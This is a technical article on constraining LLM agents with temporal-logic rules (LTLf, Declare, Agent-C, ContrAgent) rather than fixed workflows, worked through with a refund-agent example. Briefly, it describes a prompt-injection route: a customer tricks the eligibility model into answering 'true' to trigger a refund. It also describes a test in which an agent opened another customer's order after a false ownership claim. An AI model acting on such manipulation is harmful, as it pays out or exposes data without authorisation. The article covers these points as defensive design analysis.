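# Bounding autonomous agents with temporal constraints instead of workflows

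## Two ways to bound an agent: a prescribed procedure or rules over its actions

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Many agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model and act through tools, which are ordinary software functions that search a database, send an email or move money. An organisation that gives an agent such tools will usually want to limit how the agent uses them. The organisation can prescribe the procedure step by step, in a model called a workflow, or it can state rules that every sequence of actions must satisfy, for instance that no refund may come before an approval, and let the agent choose its actions within those rules. Such rules are called temporal constraints because they concern the order, presence, absence or number of actions over time. Both approaches are older than language-model agents and come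 from business process management, the discipline that studies how organisations coordinate recurring work. Researchers in that field have compared them for about twenty years.

Developers do not agree on what counts as an agent. LangChain, a company that makes software for building them, concedes that "there is no consistent definition". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and describes the usual implementation as a model using tools in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with plain text or with a structured request to run a named function, known as a tool call. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model.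 Because the model has no direct access to the database or the bank account, an organisation can intervene between the request and its execution.

Each run of an agent produces a trace, a finite, ordered record of its actions. For a language-model agent, each action is a tool call. Bounding the agent means dividing all possible traces into those the organisation accepts and those it does not. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a process specification as a set of traces over a finite set of activities, regardless of the notation used to describe the set. Workflows and constraints are two such notations. These traces omit the arguments and results of each call, so they can show that a refund happened but not whether the amount was right.

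### A refund agent with five tools

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent has five tools: V verifies the customer's identity, L looks up the order, A gets approval from a supervisor, R pays the refund, and N notifies the customer. A routine run produces the trace ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩. Without any bound, the agent could produce 3,125 different traces of length five, and infinitely many overall, because it can keep repeating tools. The shop's policy is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before looking up the order, get approval before paying, pay no more than once, and notify the customer after paying.

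The easiest way to apply such a policy is to write it into the model's instructions. Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0*, which announces a new version of its agent development kit, contains nearly the same agent, with five tools and a prompt that lists five steps for the model to follow "strictly". Google no longer recommends this for a fixed procedure, because the model may skip a step as the conversation fills up, or dismiss a failed call as irrelevant and carry on. The announcement's figure of perhaps 95 desired outcomes in 100 seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists similar failures for agents that organise their work purely through prompting: they may loop, leave out a required step, or act before checking a precondition.

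### How a workflow drives the agent

In *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (1998), van der Aalst set out the vocabulary that the field still uses. A workflow handles cases, which here are individual customer requests, by executing tasks. The process definition specifies which tasks a case needs and in what order. Van der Aalst drew workflows as Petri nets, a notation that Carl Adam Petri invented in the 1960s. A Petri net has places (circles) and transitions (rectangles), connected by arrows. Tokens in the places mark how far the case has come. Tokens move only when a transition fires, which it may do when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, with every other element on a path between them.

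The simplest refund workflow has six places in a row, *start*, p1, p2, p3, p4 and *end*, with the five tools as the transitions between them. A run begins with one token in *start*. Only V can fire, because it is the only transition with a token in the place before it. Firing V moves the token to p1, so L can now fire and V cannot. A, R and N then fire in turn, and the run ends when the token reaches *end*. The net therefore accepts exactly one trace, which is V, L, A, R, N.

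Real processes need more than tasks in sequence. Van der Aalst adopts three further types of case routing from the Workflow Management Coalition, an industry body that published a standard glossary in 1995.

Some orders do not qualify for a refund, so the designer adds another transition from p2 to *end*. This transition calls N, which tells the customer the request has failed. A token in p2 now enables both A and N, and whichever fires first consumes the token and disables the other. The net now also accepts ⟨V, L, N⟩.

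If the supervisor can decide without waiting for the order record, the net can use a parallel split followed by a join. V puts one token in a place before L and another in a place before A, and R requires a token from the place after each of them. L and A can fire in either order, but R can fire only after both. Under the usual reading of Petri nets, only one transition fires at a time, so there are two possible traces, ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩ and ⟨V, A, L, R, N⟩.

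A loop requires one more transition. The agent should be able to search again if the customer mistypes the order number, so the designer adds a second lookup transition that takes the token from the place after L and puts it back there. The agent can then repeat L any number of times before moving on.

Because the net specifies every possible move, a designer can check it before it handles any customers. The standard test is soundness, which *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) defines by three conditions. The net can reach the end from every state it can get into. When a token arrives in the end place, no other tokens remain in the net. Every transition can fire in at least one reachable state, so every step in the net is possible. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) puts this more simply,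 saying that procedures should eventually terminate without leaving tokens behind and that each task should have the potential to run.

Two faulty versions of the refund net show the kind of mistake the test finds. In the first, V produces a single token that either L or A can take, but R still needs both to finish. If the agent looks up the order, the approval can no longer happen and the run hangs forever. In the second, V correctly produces two tokens, but L and A each put one in the same input place of R, so R can fire twice and refund the customer twice.

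Soundness depends only on a net's form, so a net that starts with payment and ends with identity verification still passes. In *Declarative workflows* (2009), van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg separate this kind of check from checks that need domain knowledge, such as whether a hospital's process could give one patient two incompatible drugs. The first condition requires only that a way out always exist, so the agent in the net with the repeating lookup may never take it.

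### Where the language model sits

Today's agent frameworks use the same sort of graph but describe it in different terms. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework, Haystack, Flowise and Langflow have different interfaces, but all build a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, routers, loops, nested workflows and human checkpoints, and whose edges carry data and transfer control. Older business software has become more like these frameworks. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established workflow automation platforms now offer blocks that call a language model to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right employee.

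A model in a workflow can work inside a step that the graph prescribes, as in drafting, or choose which step comes next, as in routing. Google's redesigned refund process uses a model for each job. Ordinary code fetches the purchase history. A model then compares the complaint with the refund policy and must output exactly "true" or "false". A short function reads the answer and sends the case either to the refund step or to the step that closes the ticket. After a refund, a second model drafts and sends the confirmation email, and ordinary code closes the ticket.

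The two positions carry different risks. The email model can write a bad email or fail to send one, but it cannot reach the refund tool. The eligibility model cannot reach that tool either, but its one-word answer decides whether the customer gets a refund. Google presents the graph as a boundary against prompt injection, which is text planted in the input to hijack the model, because a manipulated model has no path to an unauthorised action. This holds for actions outside the graph, but the refund is one edge away from the eligibility model, so a customer whose message tricks that model into answering "true" can trigger it through a permitted path. The sample code also checks only whether the letters "true" occur somewhere in the reply, so "Not true" would trigger a refund as well.

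Taking the ordering of steps away from the model also saves tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and therefore money. In Google's illustrative comparison, which used mock tool responses, the prompted agent used 5,152 tokens and took 7.2 seconds per run, while the workflow used 2,265 tokens and took 5.7 seconds. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which concerns turning recorded agent runs into fixed workflows, sorts systems by how much they leave to the model. Systems in which code does everything use no tokens at run time. Those that call a model only to interpret or classify something at specific stages use 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and those in which agents reason within a limited scope between fixed checkpoints use 10,000 to 50,000.

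Developers' guides mostly present a choice between two designs. Anthropic defines workflows as systems that orchestrate models and tools "through predefined code paths". It recommends them for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems with an unpredictable number of steps. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft recommends a workflow when the process has well-defined steps or the developer needs explicit control over their order, and an agent when the task is open-ended or conversational. Google adds that a traditional workflow covering every edge case is complex and impractical to build. Neither design quite fits a refund desk, which may have a few rules that must never be broken and a great deal of variety in everything else. Temporal constraints suit that case because they let the model choose the order of its actions while ruling out sequences the organisation cannot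 accept.

### The same policy as four constraints

The shop can restate its policy without drawing any path at all. Four constraints cover what the policy asks for in words.

| Constraint | What it requires | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| precedence(V, L) | L may happen only after V has happened | ⟨L, V, A, R, N⟩ |
| precedence(A, R) | R may happen only after A has happened | ⟨V, L, R, N⟩ |
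| response(R, N) | N must follow, sooner or later, after every R | ⟨V, L, N, A, R⟩ |
| at most one R | R may happen once or not at all | ⟨V, L, A, R, R, N⟩ |

Each of these names stands for a formula in temporal logic, but the ordinary meanings are enough for now. Precedence means the agent can pay a refund only after getting an approval, though it may get an approval and never pay. Response means that once the agent pays, it must later send a notification. Under both rules, other calls can come between the two actions. The fourth rule is needed because precedence(A, R) on its own would let a single approval cover any number of refunds.

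The designer of the net had to add places and arrows to allow these variations, but the rules allow them without changes. The refusal ⟨V, L, N⟩ satisfies all four rules, as do the early approval ⟨V, A, L, R, N⟩ and the repeated lookup ⟨V, L, L, A, R, N⟩. If the agent uses every tool exactly once, the rules accept ten of the 120 possible orders, compared with one for the plain sequence and two for the parallel version. The shop would not want three of those ten, because in them the agent pays before it has verified anyone.

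Constraints also treat the end of a run differently. A workflow moves the case from step to step and finishes when the token reaches the last place. An agent that does nothing satisfies all four constraints, so the model's instructions have to give it the goal of serving the customer. In *Constraint-Based Workflow Models* (2007), Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues pointed out that a constraint-based process may have many states in which one could properly close it, whereas a procedural one closes automatically at its final state. The refund agent can stop after V, L or A, but not between R and N. At that point response(R, N) does not hold, but a later N would repair it, so Pesic and colleagues call the constraint temporarily violated. A second R, however, causes a violation that no later action can repair.

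### Open-world and closed-world readings

The main difference between the two notations is how they treat what the designer left out. A workflow normally has a closed-world reading, in which anything it does not show is forbidden. Alman and colleagues note that the usual methods for comparing records with a procedural model follow this convention and penalise any activity missing from the model. Constraints have an open-world reading, in which, as van der Aalst and colleagues put it, "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden".

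Google's refund example happens to show how a closed-world model turns an omission into a prohibition. The original prompt tells the model to issue a refund if the customer is eligible, then send an email, then close the ticket. On a natural reading, a customer who is refused a refund still gets the email. In the graph, the branch for ineligible customers goes directly to closing the ticket, so they never get the email, even though nobody wrote a rule against sending it.

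Suppose the refund agent gets a sixth tool, which searches the courier's delivery records. Under the workflow, the agent can't use it until someone decides where the search belongs and redraws the net, whereas under the constraints it can use the tool immediately, at any point and any number of times. That is convenient for a harmless search, but if the tool paid out store credit instead, the agent could use it just as freely and without approval, because no approval rule covers it.

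*A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management*, by Pesic and van der Aalst, describes constraint modelling as working "outside-to-inside", where the designer starts with every conceivable behaviour and excludes some with each added rule. A procedural designer starts with one way of doing the job and adds others. Their example is a requirement that A and B must not both occur in the same case, which can be written as a one-line constraint. In a procedural language, the designer tends to add a decision step before A and B, fix when it happens and supply conditions for choosing, and will probably also assume that A or B happens only once. The original requirement included none of these details. Pesic and van der Aalst call adding them over-specification, and expect it to give the people doing the work less choice and to make changes to the model necessary more often.

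Van der Aalst and colleagues use rules to describe how a hospital treats patients with a suspected fracture. Surgery, fixation and a plaster cast all require an earlier X-ray, a patient must not get both a cast and fixation, and everyone receives at least one of four treatments. Painkillers and further examinations and X-rays can come at any stage, and the modeller does not have to draw arrows for them. A procedural version would have to specify who chooses between a cast and fixation, and when.

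The same notation can be read in more than one way. Alman and colleagues propose giving procedural models an open-world reading as well, so that procedural and constraint models can be used together. Pesic and van der Aalst stress that constraints can be as strict as one likes. A model with enough constraints prescribes the process completely, while they call a model with none "anarchic".

### From program verification to process frames

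The logic behind temporal constraints comes from the study of computer programs. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic as a language for stating what a program must always, never or eventually do, so that people could verify the program against those requirements.

Van der Aalst described in 1998 how developers had moved data out of individual applications and into database systems in the 1970s, then separated out user interfaces in the 1980s and business procedures in the 1990s. The procedures went into workflow management systems, where they could be changed without rewriting the applications that supported them. But these systems enforced each procedure as drawn and gained a reputation for rigidity. Researchers first responded by letting users skip steps or edit the model while a case was running. Pesic and van der Aalst thought in 2006 that this did not address the cause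 of the rigidity. Staff in many companies cannot be expected to edit process models, and an edited model still prescribes a procedure, so it will soon need editing again.

They proposed the language ConDec instead, with a starting set of more than twenty constraint templates. Each template pairs a graphical symbol with a formula in temporal logic, so users can draw a rule without reading the formula. The following year, *DECLARE*, by Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, presented a prototype system for loosely structured processes, and the language was later called Declare too. By 2009 the group described its aim as balancing flexibility and support. They observed that an email program lets people do anything in any order but hardly helps them with the process they are in, while a workflow system helps a great deal but permits little.

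In all this work a human employee had the freedom, but Dumas, Fournier and colleagues gave it to software in *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (2022), a research manifesto whose journal version appeared in 2023. They imagined systems that run business processes largely on their own within a process frame, the set of procedures and constraints that limits what the system may do. In their account, a Petri net makes a tight frame and a set of temporal logic constraints makes a looser one. Their running example is a refrigerated truck whose cooling fails on the road. The system has to find a service station, reroute the truck and decide whether to send a replacement, all of which add steps to the original plan.

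A second manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), followed after language-model agents had arrived in companies. It puts the agent at the centre and distinguishes autonomy from automation. Automation executes predefined tasks exactly as specified, while an autonomous agent perceives, reasons and chooses how to act within a frame. The manifesto divides this frame into an operational frame, which specifies the behaviour that gets the job done, and a normative frame, which specifies what the agent must and must not do, however it does the job.

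A university's rule that an agent must reject any assignment handed in after the deadline illustrates the difference. The rule is normative. An operational frame might add a procedure in which the agent retrieves the student's name and ID, records them in the database, and emails the student. The manifesto suggests replacing these three steps with a single prohibition against deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent could then decide whether to send the email or make the database entry first.

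Replacing the procedure with the prohibition removes the requirement to perform the two steps, as well as their order. Written as a temporal constraint, the prohibition is precedence(inform, delete), which applies only if the agent deletes something. An agent that rejects the assignment, keeps the file, records nothing and writes to nobody still obeys it. If the university cares about the database entry and the email for their own sake, it has to require them with constraints of the form response(reject, record) and response(reject, inform). These still leave the order of the two steps open, which is the freedom sought in the manifesto.

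Calvanese and colleagues group Declare, a constraint language, with the standard diagram notation for workflows, because both mainly specify the behaviour needed to reach a business goal. Their distinction between operational and normative frames is therefore not the same as the one between workflows and constraints. They write that Declare's constraints suit norms well, but that people typically use them to steer execution, and that the language has no explicit notion of an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. The refund policy shows why it can be hard to tell a norm from an operational step. "No refund without approval" is plainly a norm, but "Notify the customer after a refund" could be a duty to the customer or just the last step of the job, and the constraint response(R, N) is the same in either case.

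## How a temporal constraint is written

Constraint names such as precedence(A, R) abbreviate formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf). According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in work on verifying language-model agents.

### Next, until, eventually and always

The simplest formula is the name of an action, which is true at a step if the agent performs that action at that step. Longer formulas use ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), plus four operators that relate a step to later ones. The definitions below follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The last column applies each operator at the first step of the refund agent's routine trace ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩.

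| Formula | When it is true at a step | At the first step of ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | A following step exists, and φ is true there | X L is true, X A is false |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or at a later step, and φ is true at every step from now until just before that one | ¬R U A is true, ¬L U A is false |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F R is true |
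| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬R is false |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. Only next and until are basic. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails. (Where De Giacomo and Vardi explain until in words, they have its two halves the wrong way round, but their formal definition is the one in the table.)

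The formula ¬R U A forbids a refund before the approval, but it also requires the approval to happen. The refusal ⟨V, L, N⟩ therefore violates it, although the agent paid nothing. To express only "no refund without approval", the formula must also allow every run with no refund, which gives (¬R U A) ∨ G ¬R.

### What changes when the trace ends

Pnueli's original logic describes computations that never stop. LTLf applies the same syntax to finite traces, and De Giacomo and Vardi show that this changes the meaning of some familiar formulas. On an infinite trace, G F N means that notifications keep coming forever. On a finite trace, it requires only that the last step be a notification, because F N must hold at every step and the last step has no later ones. F G N, which on an infinite trace means that the agent does nothing but notify from some point on, has the same meaning as G F N on a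 finite trace. G(R → F N) is still useful on finite traces because it requires a notification at or after every refund.

Because the trace ends, there are also two "next" operators. The strong next, X φ, requires a following step at which φ is true, so it is always false at the last step. The weak next, ¬X ¬φ, requires φ to be true at the following step only if there is one, so it is always true at the last step. On endless traces the two are equivalent.

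Suppose the shop wants a notification directly after every refund, and the agent stops right after paying a refund. With the strong next, G(R → X N) rejects the run, as the shop would want. The weak next would accept it. A prohibition needs the weak next. If the rule is that no refund may directly follow another, the strong version G(R → X ¬R) rejects a run that ends with its only refund, because it requires a further step that is not a refund. Lecture slides by Patrizi define both operators, but write Declare's rule that two tasks may not come next to each other as G(a → X ¬b), using the strong next. Under the slides' definition, that formula rejects every run ending in a.

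An agent that answers the customer without calling any tool leaves an empty trace. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) explicitly allows empty traces. With no steps, "always" formulas hold and "eventually" formulas fail.

### Declare's templates

A modeller using Declare's templates only has to fill in the actions. The plain-language meanings below follow the definitions that Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues gave participants in the reading experiments reported in *Understanding Declare models* (2014). C stands for the tool that pays store credit.

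| Template | Plain meaning | Formula | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| existence(N) | N happens at least once | F N | ⟨V, L, N⟩ | ⟨V, L⟩ |
| at most one R | R happens once or not at all | ¬F(R ∧ X F R) | ⟨A, R, N⟩ | ⟨A, R, R, N⟩ |
| precedence(A, R) | R happens only after A has happened | (¬R U A) ∨ G ¬R | ⟨A, L, R⟩ | ⟨L, R, A⟩ |
| response(R, N) | After every R, N follows sooner or later | G(R → F N) | ⟨R, L, N⟩ | ⟨N, R⟩ |
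| succession(A, R) | Precedence and response together | ((¬R U A) ∨ G ¬R) ∧ G(A → F R) | ⟨A, L, R⟩ | ⟨A, L⟩ |
| chain response(R, N) | N follows directly after every R | G(R → X N) | ⟨A, R, N⟩ | ⟨R, L, N⟩ |
| not-coexistence(R, C) | R and C never happen in the same run | ¬(F R ∧ F C) | ⟨A, C, N⟩ | ⟨C, A, R⟩ |
| negative response(N, R) | Once N has happened, R may not follow | G(N → G ¬R) | ⟨A, R, N⟩ | ⟨N, A, R⟩ |

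The formula for "at most one R" holds when no refund is followed by another refund at a later step. The numbers in such templates can vary, and Haisjackl and colleagues list "at least n times", "at most n times" and "exactly n times". Succession would be a poor choice for the refund desk because it would require the agent to pay whenever a supervisor approves, even if the customer has since withdrawn the request.

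### Triggers and vacuous satisfaction

Most templates that relate two actions have a trigger, which activates the rule, and a target, which the rule requires or forbids. In response(R, N), the refund is the trigger and the notification is the target. The refund is also the trigger in precedence(A, R), although it is listed second, because an approval alone does not require the agent to do anything. In succession and not-coexistence, either action can be the trigger. Existence(N) has no trigger and applies to every run.

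If the trigger never occurs, the trace satisfies the constraint vacuously. The refusal ⟨V, L, N⟩ satisfies both response(R, N) and precedence(A, R) because it contains no refund. In G(R → F N), the condition R is false at every step, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true in logic.

Vacuous satisfaction is appropriate for a refund rule, since many requests should end without a refund. Adding existence(R) would prevent it, but would also force the agent to refund every customer. However, satisfaction alone can be a misleading measure of good behaviour, because an agent that never pays a refund satisfies every such rule. Analysts of recorded traces therefore also count how often the trigger occurred.

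### A workflow in temporal logic

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023) were early to apply temporal logic to language-model agents, in *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents*. In their framework, a developer lists the kinds of text an agent may produce and connects them with "or", "next" and "until". They use it to specify ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool use. Their formula requires a question, then a repeated sequence of thought, action, action input and observation until a final thought appears, and then the answer. Their "next" takes a list of items and requires them in that order, so it is broader than the "next" operator in LTLf.

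This specification uses the vocabulary of temporal constraints but works as a workflow. It lists each permitted step and what may follow it, and the framework treats any other transition as an error. The model still determines what to write in each step, including which tool to call.

### Rules about particular files, orders and customers

A Declare template contains only the names of actions, which is not enough to express many rules. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. If it opens file 1, opens file 2 and closes file 2, the trace satisfies response(open, close) even though file 1 is still open, because a closing follows each opening.

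*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) deals with this by recording each step as a tool name with its arguments, its result and its position in the trace. Its language also has quantifiers, which make a rule apply to every value of some kind that occurs in the trace. The file rule becomes "for every file f, G(open(f) → F close(f))". To check it, the program collects the values, substitutes each one into the formula and evaluates the resulting formulas separately, so file 1 now fails.

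The same language can express rules about tool results. One such rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer to have appeared in some tool's output. This rule catches an order number the model made up, but not a false statement about a real order.

### Opening an order: Agent-C's rule against plain precedence

The refund policy's first constraint, precedence(V, L), allows a lookup only after an identity check. It does not specify whose identity the agent must check, whether the check must succeed, or whose order the agent may then open. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that covers all three, as part of Agent-C, the paper's system for enforcing constraints on tool calls.

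Agent-C's language has five basic forms. Forall puts a condition on every call to a tool, and Exists requires at least one call that meets a condition. Before and After resemble precedence and response but add conditions on the data. Seq requires two calls to occur in a given order, so a run with neither call violates Seq but vacuously satisfies Before. Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, to the result of an earlier call through output(), and to the current contents of a database through state().

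The rule for opening orders uses Before. In simplified notation, it requires the following for every order o and every step t:

open(o) at t → there is a step s < t with identify at s ∧ result(s) ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(o) = result(s) ∧ o exists

The identity check searches for a customer by email address and returns the customer's ID, or an error message if it finds nobody. Agent-C reads the order's owner from the database just before the agent opens the order, and compares that owner with the ID from the earlier search. The two rules give different verdicts on three of these five runs.

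| What the agent does | precedence(V, L) | Agent-C's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an order without identifying anyone | Rejects | Rejects |
| Gets "user not found" from the identity check, then opens an order | Accepts | Rejects |
| Identifies one customer, then opens another customer's order | Accepts | Rejects |
| Identifies the customer, then tries to open an order that does not exist | Accepts | Rejects |
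| Identifies the customer, then opens that customer's order | Accepts | Accepts |

A case like the third run occurred in one of Kamath and colleagues' adversarial tests. A simulated customer called Sophia Hernandez asked to return a laptop from Ethan Thomas's order and insisted that both accounts were hers. An agent under a different rule-based guard, AgentSpec, correctly identified Hernandez and then tried to fetch Thomas's order. Precedence(V, L) would not have stopped it, because the identity check had already succeeded.

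Adding data makes a rule more exact, but also gives its author more chances to get a detail wrong. The shop in these tests lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the order rule as printed mentions only email. A companion rule, for opening customer records, joins two Before rules with "or", one for each method. Each Before rule applies to every call that opens a record during the run, so the combined rule requires that either every call follows an email check or every call follows a name and postcode check. A run that opened one customer's record after an email check and another's after a name and postcode check would violate the rule, even though both calls followed valid checks.

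The rule on where refunds go, by contrast, is looser than the policy. The policy permits refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues call their formula a faithful translation, but for gift cards it tests only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". Taken alone, it would accept a gift card in somebody else's account.

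The language cannot express some conditions. A condition written with After cannot refer to the result of the later call, because that result does not exist when the agent makes the earlier call. A rule that a notification must follow every refund therefore accepts a notification that fails to arrive. The language also lacks a next operator, so it cannot express chain response, though Kamath and colleagues say they could add one. State conditions work only if the tools' developers supply functions that read the database and no other process changes the data in the meantime.

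### Amounts, counts and permissions

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, which presents the ContrAgent system, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) instead keep the ordinary LTLf operators and put the data into the basic statements that the operators connect, called interaction predicates. Call(refund) is true if the agent is calling the refund tool, Perm(Q) if the caller holds permission Q, Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 if the refund is at most $42, and Cnt(refund) ≤ 1 if the run contains no more than one refund so far. Other predicates test whether an argument or a tool's result matches a pattern.

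At each event, ContrAgent determines which predicates are true from the current call and stored values such as counters. It then evaluates the temporal formula on those truth values alone, so all arithmetic happens outside the logic. "Next" refers to the agent's next action, not to the result of the current call.

Counters keep formulas short. In pure LTLf, "at most two transfers" is ¬F(T ∧ X F(T ∧ X F T)), where T is a transfer, and raising the limit by one adds another nested layer. With a counter, the rule is G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2), and raising the limit changes only the number.

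One example from Xiao and colleagues requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. If the agent has the approval and proposes a $50 refund, Call(refund) is true but the limit predicate is false, so ContrAgent rejects the call before any money is paid. The example uses the strong form of until, so a run with no approval fails even if the agent never tries to pay a refund. For a similar rule that allows refunds only after a policy check, they add the alternative G ¬Call(refund), which lets a run without the check pass if the agent never calls refund.

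Rules that depend on database facts are harder to write this way. When Xiao and colleagues wrote rules for a customer-service benchmark, they kept the 37 that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that depend on the database. Agent-C's ownership condition also depends on the database.

### Deadlines

LTLf can constrain the order of actions but not the time between them. Response(R, N) accepts a notification that comes a minute or a month after the refund. A designer can limit the number of actions in between, for instance by requiring N at one of the next two steps with G(R → (X N ∨ X X N)), but two steps can take any length of time.

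ContrAgent has a predicate that reads a clock to measure the time since an earlier event. Xiao and colleagues describe this predicate as an addition to the software that is outside their formal model. Because the system evaluates predicates only when an event arrives, a deadline can pass undetected while the agent does nothing.

Signal temporal logic includes time limits in its operators, so a formula can require a notification within 24 hours. It describes quantities that vary continuously, such as a robot's distance from a wall, and gives a numerical margin by which a system meets or misses a requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls it a natural fit for robots and other agents that control physical equipment.

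### What the agent must do, and what it may rely on

An agent can follow some rules only if other systems work properly. ContrAgent therefore writes each rule as a contract with two formulas, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the assumption is that the policy service provides valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

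The assumption may use only predicates about things the environment controls, such as tool results, user input and granted permissions. The guarantee may also use predicates about things the agent controls, such as which calls it makes, with what arguments and how many times. When something goes wrong, this division helps an operator tell whether the agent broke a rule or received bad data.

An assumption is different from a trigger. In "notify the customer after every refund", the refund is a trigger, and it belongs in the guarantee because the agent decides whether to issue it. Putting the refund in the assumption would class the agent's own action as a circumstance beyond its control.

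The agent satisfies the contract if its trace makes "assumption → guarantee" true. If the assumption fails, the agent therefore satisfies the contract whatever it does, just as when a trigger never occurs. For example, if the policy service sends invalid data, the formula alone would allow a refund of any size. ContrAgent prevents this during a run by also blocking events that permanently violate an assumption.

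## How a constraint is checked and enforced while the agent runs

An LTLf formula is true or false of a complete trace, but a program that enforces it must decide whether to allow each tool call without knowing the rest of the trace. The standard method converts the formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads each action.

### From formula to automaton

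Every temporal operator splits into a requirement on the current step and one on the steps after it. G φ requires φ now and G φ afterwards. F φ requires φ now or F φ afterwards. φ U ψ requires either ψ now, or φ now and φ U ψ afterwards. After reading an action, a program can evaluate the part about the current step, leaving a formula about the rest of the trace.

The constraint response(R, N) stands for G(R → F N), where R is a refund and N is a notification. Any action except a refund leaves this formula unchanged. A refund changes it to F N ∧ G(R → F N), because a notification is now due and the general rule still applies. The new formula stays until the agent calls N, which restores the original. Only these two formulas can occur, however long the run, and they become the two states of the automaton.

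*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* builds automata in essentially this way. The procedure starts with the original formula, computes the formula that would remain to be satisfied after each possible action, adds a state for each new formula, and stops when no new ones appear. A state is accepting, meaning the trace may end there, if its formula holds when no further steps follow. The state for G(R → F N) is therefore accepting, and the state for F N is not.

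For precedence(A, R), the formula (¬R U A) ∨ G ¬R stays the same after V, L or N. An approval reduces it to "true" and a refund before any approval reduces it to "false", so its automaton has three states.

| Constraint | State | May the trace end here? | Where each action leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| precedence(A, R) | *unapproved* (start) | Yes | A to *approved*, R to *broken*, anything else back to *unapproved* |
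| | *approved* | Yes | Everything back to *approved* |
| | *broken* | No | Everything back to *broken* |
| response(R, N) | *settled* (start) | Yes | R to *owing*, anything else back to *settled* |
| | *owing* | No | N to *settled*, anything else back to *owing* |

### The four verdicts

Whether a state is accepting shows only how things would stand if the run ended at once. *Owing* and *broken* are both non-accepting, yet the agent can still recover from the first. A monitor, the program that follows the automaton during a run, therefore distinguishes four verdicts:

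- Satisfied for now: the trace so far satisfies the constraint, but some continuation would violate it.
- Satisfied for good: the trace satisfies the constraint and so does every continuation.
- Violated for now: the trace violates the constraint, but some continuation would satisfy it.
- Violated for good: the trace violates the constraint and so does every continuation.

The verdict depends only on the current state and the states reachable from it, so a program can label every state in advance. An accepting state means "satisfied for good" if it leads only to accepting states, and "satisfied for now" otherwise. A non-accepting state means "violated for good" if it leads only to non-accepting states, and "violated for now" otherwise. (The labelling procedure printed in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* gives two conditions for "violated for now" that no state can meet together,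 but its definitions of the verdicts are sound.)

The routine refund trace produces these verdicts:

| Latest action | precedence(A, R) | response(R, N) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| V | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| L | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| A | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now |
| R | Satisfied for good | Violated for now |
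| N | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now |

If the agent skips the approval and produces ⟨V, L, R⟩, the refund moves the first automaton to *broken*, and precedence(A, R) is permanently violated. Response(R, N) never reaches a final verdict while the run continues, because another refund can always leave it unsatisfied and another notification can always satisfy it again.

### Automaton size and formula progression

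Each state of the automaton corresponds to a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A formula with n subformulas has up to 2ⁿ such sets, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the formula's length. The automaton may also be nondeterministic, because an "or" in the formula can let one action lead to several states. A monitor needs a single current state, and the usual conversion to a deterministic automaton creates one new state for each set of old ones. This can raise the number of states to the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

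Single Declare templates stay far below this limit, as the two examples show. Combining constraints in one automaton increases the number of states. The four refund constraints together need nine states. Ten precedence constraints over twenty different actions need 1,025, because the automaton must track which of the ten enabling actions have already occurred.

ContrAgent, the enforcement system of Xiao and colleagues, stores only the formula that remains after the actions so far, instead of building the full automaton. It rewrites this formula after each new action, a technique called formula progression. On the routine refund trace, it would rewrite the precedence formula into itself twice and then into "true", without computing the *broken* state. The work per action depends on the formulas and on evaluating their predicates, not on the length of the trace.

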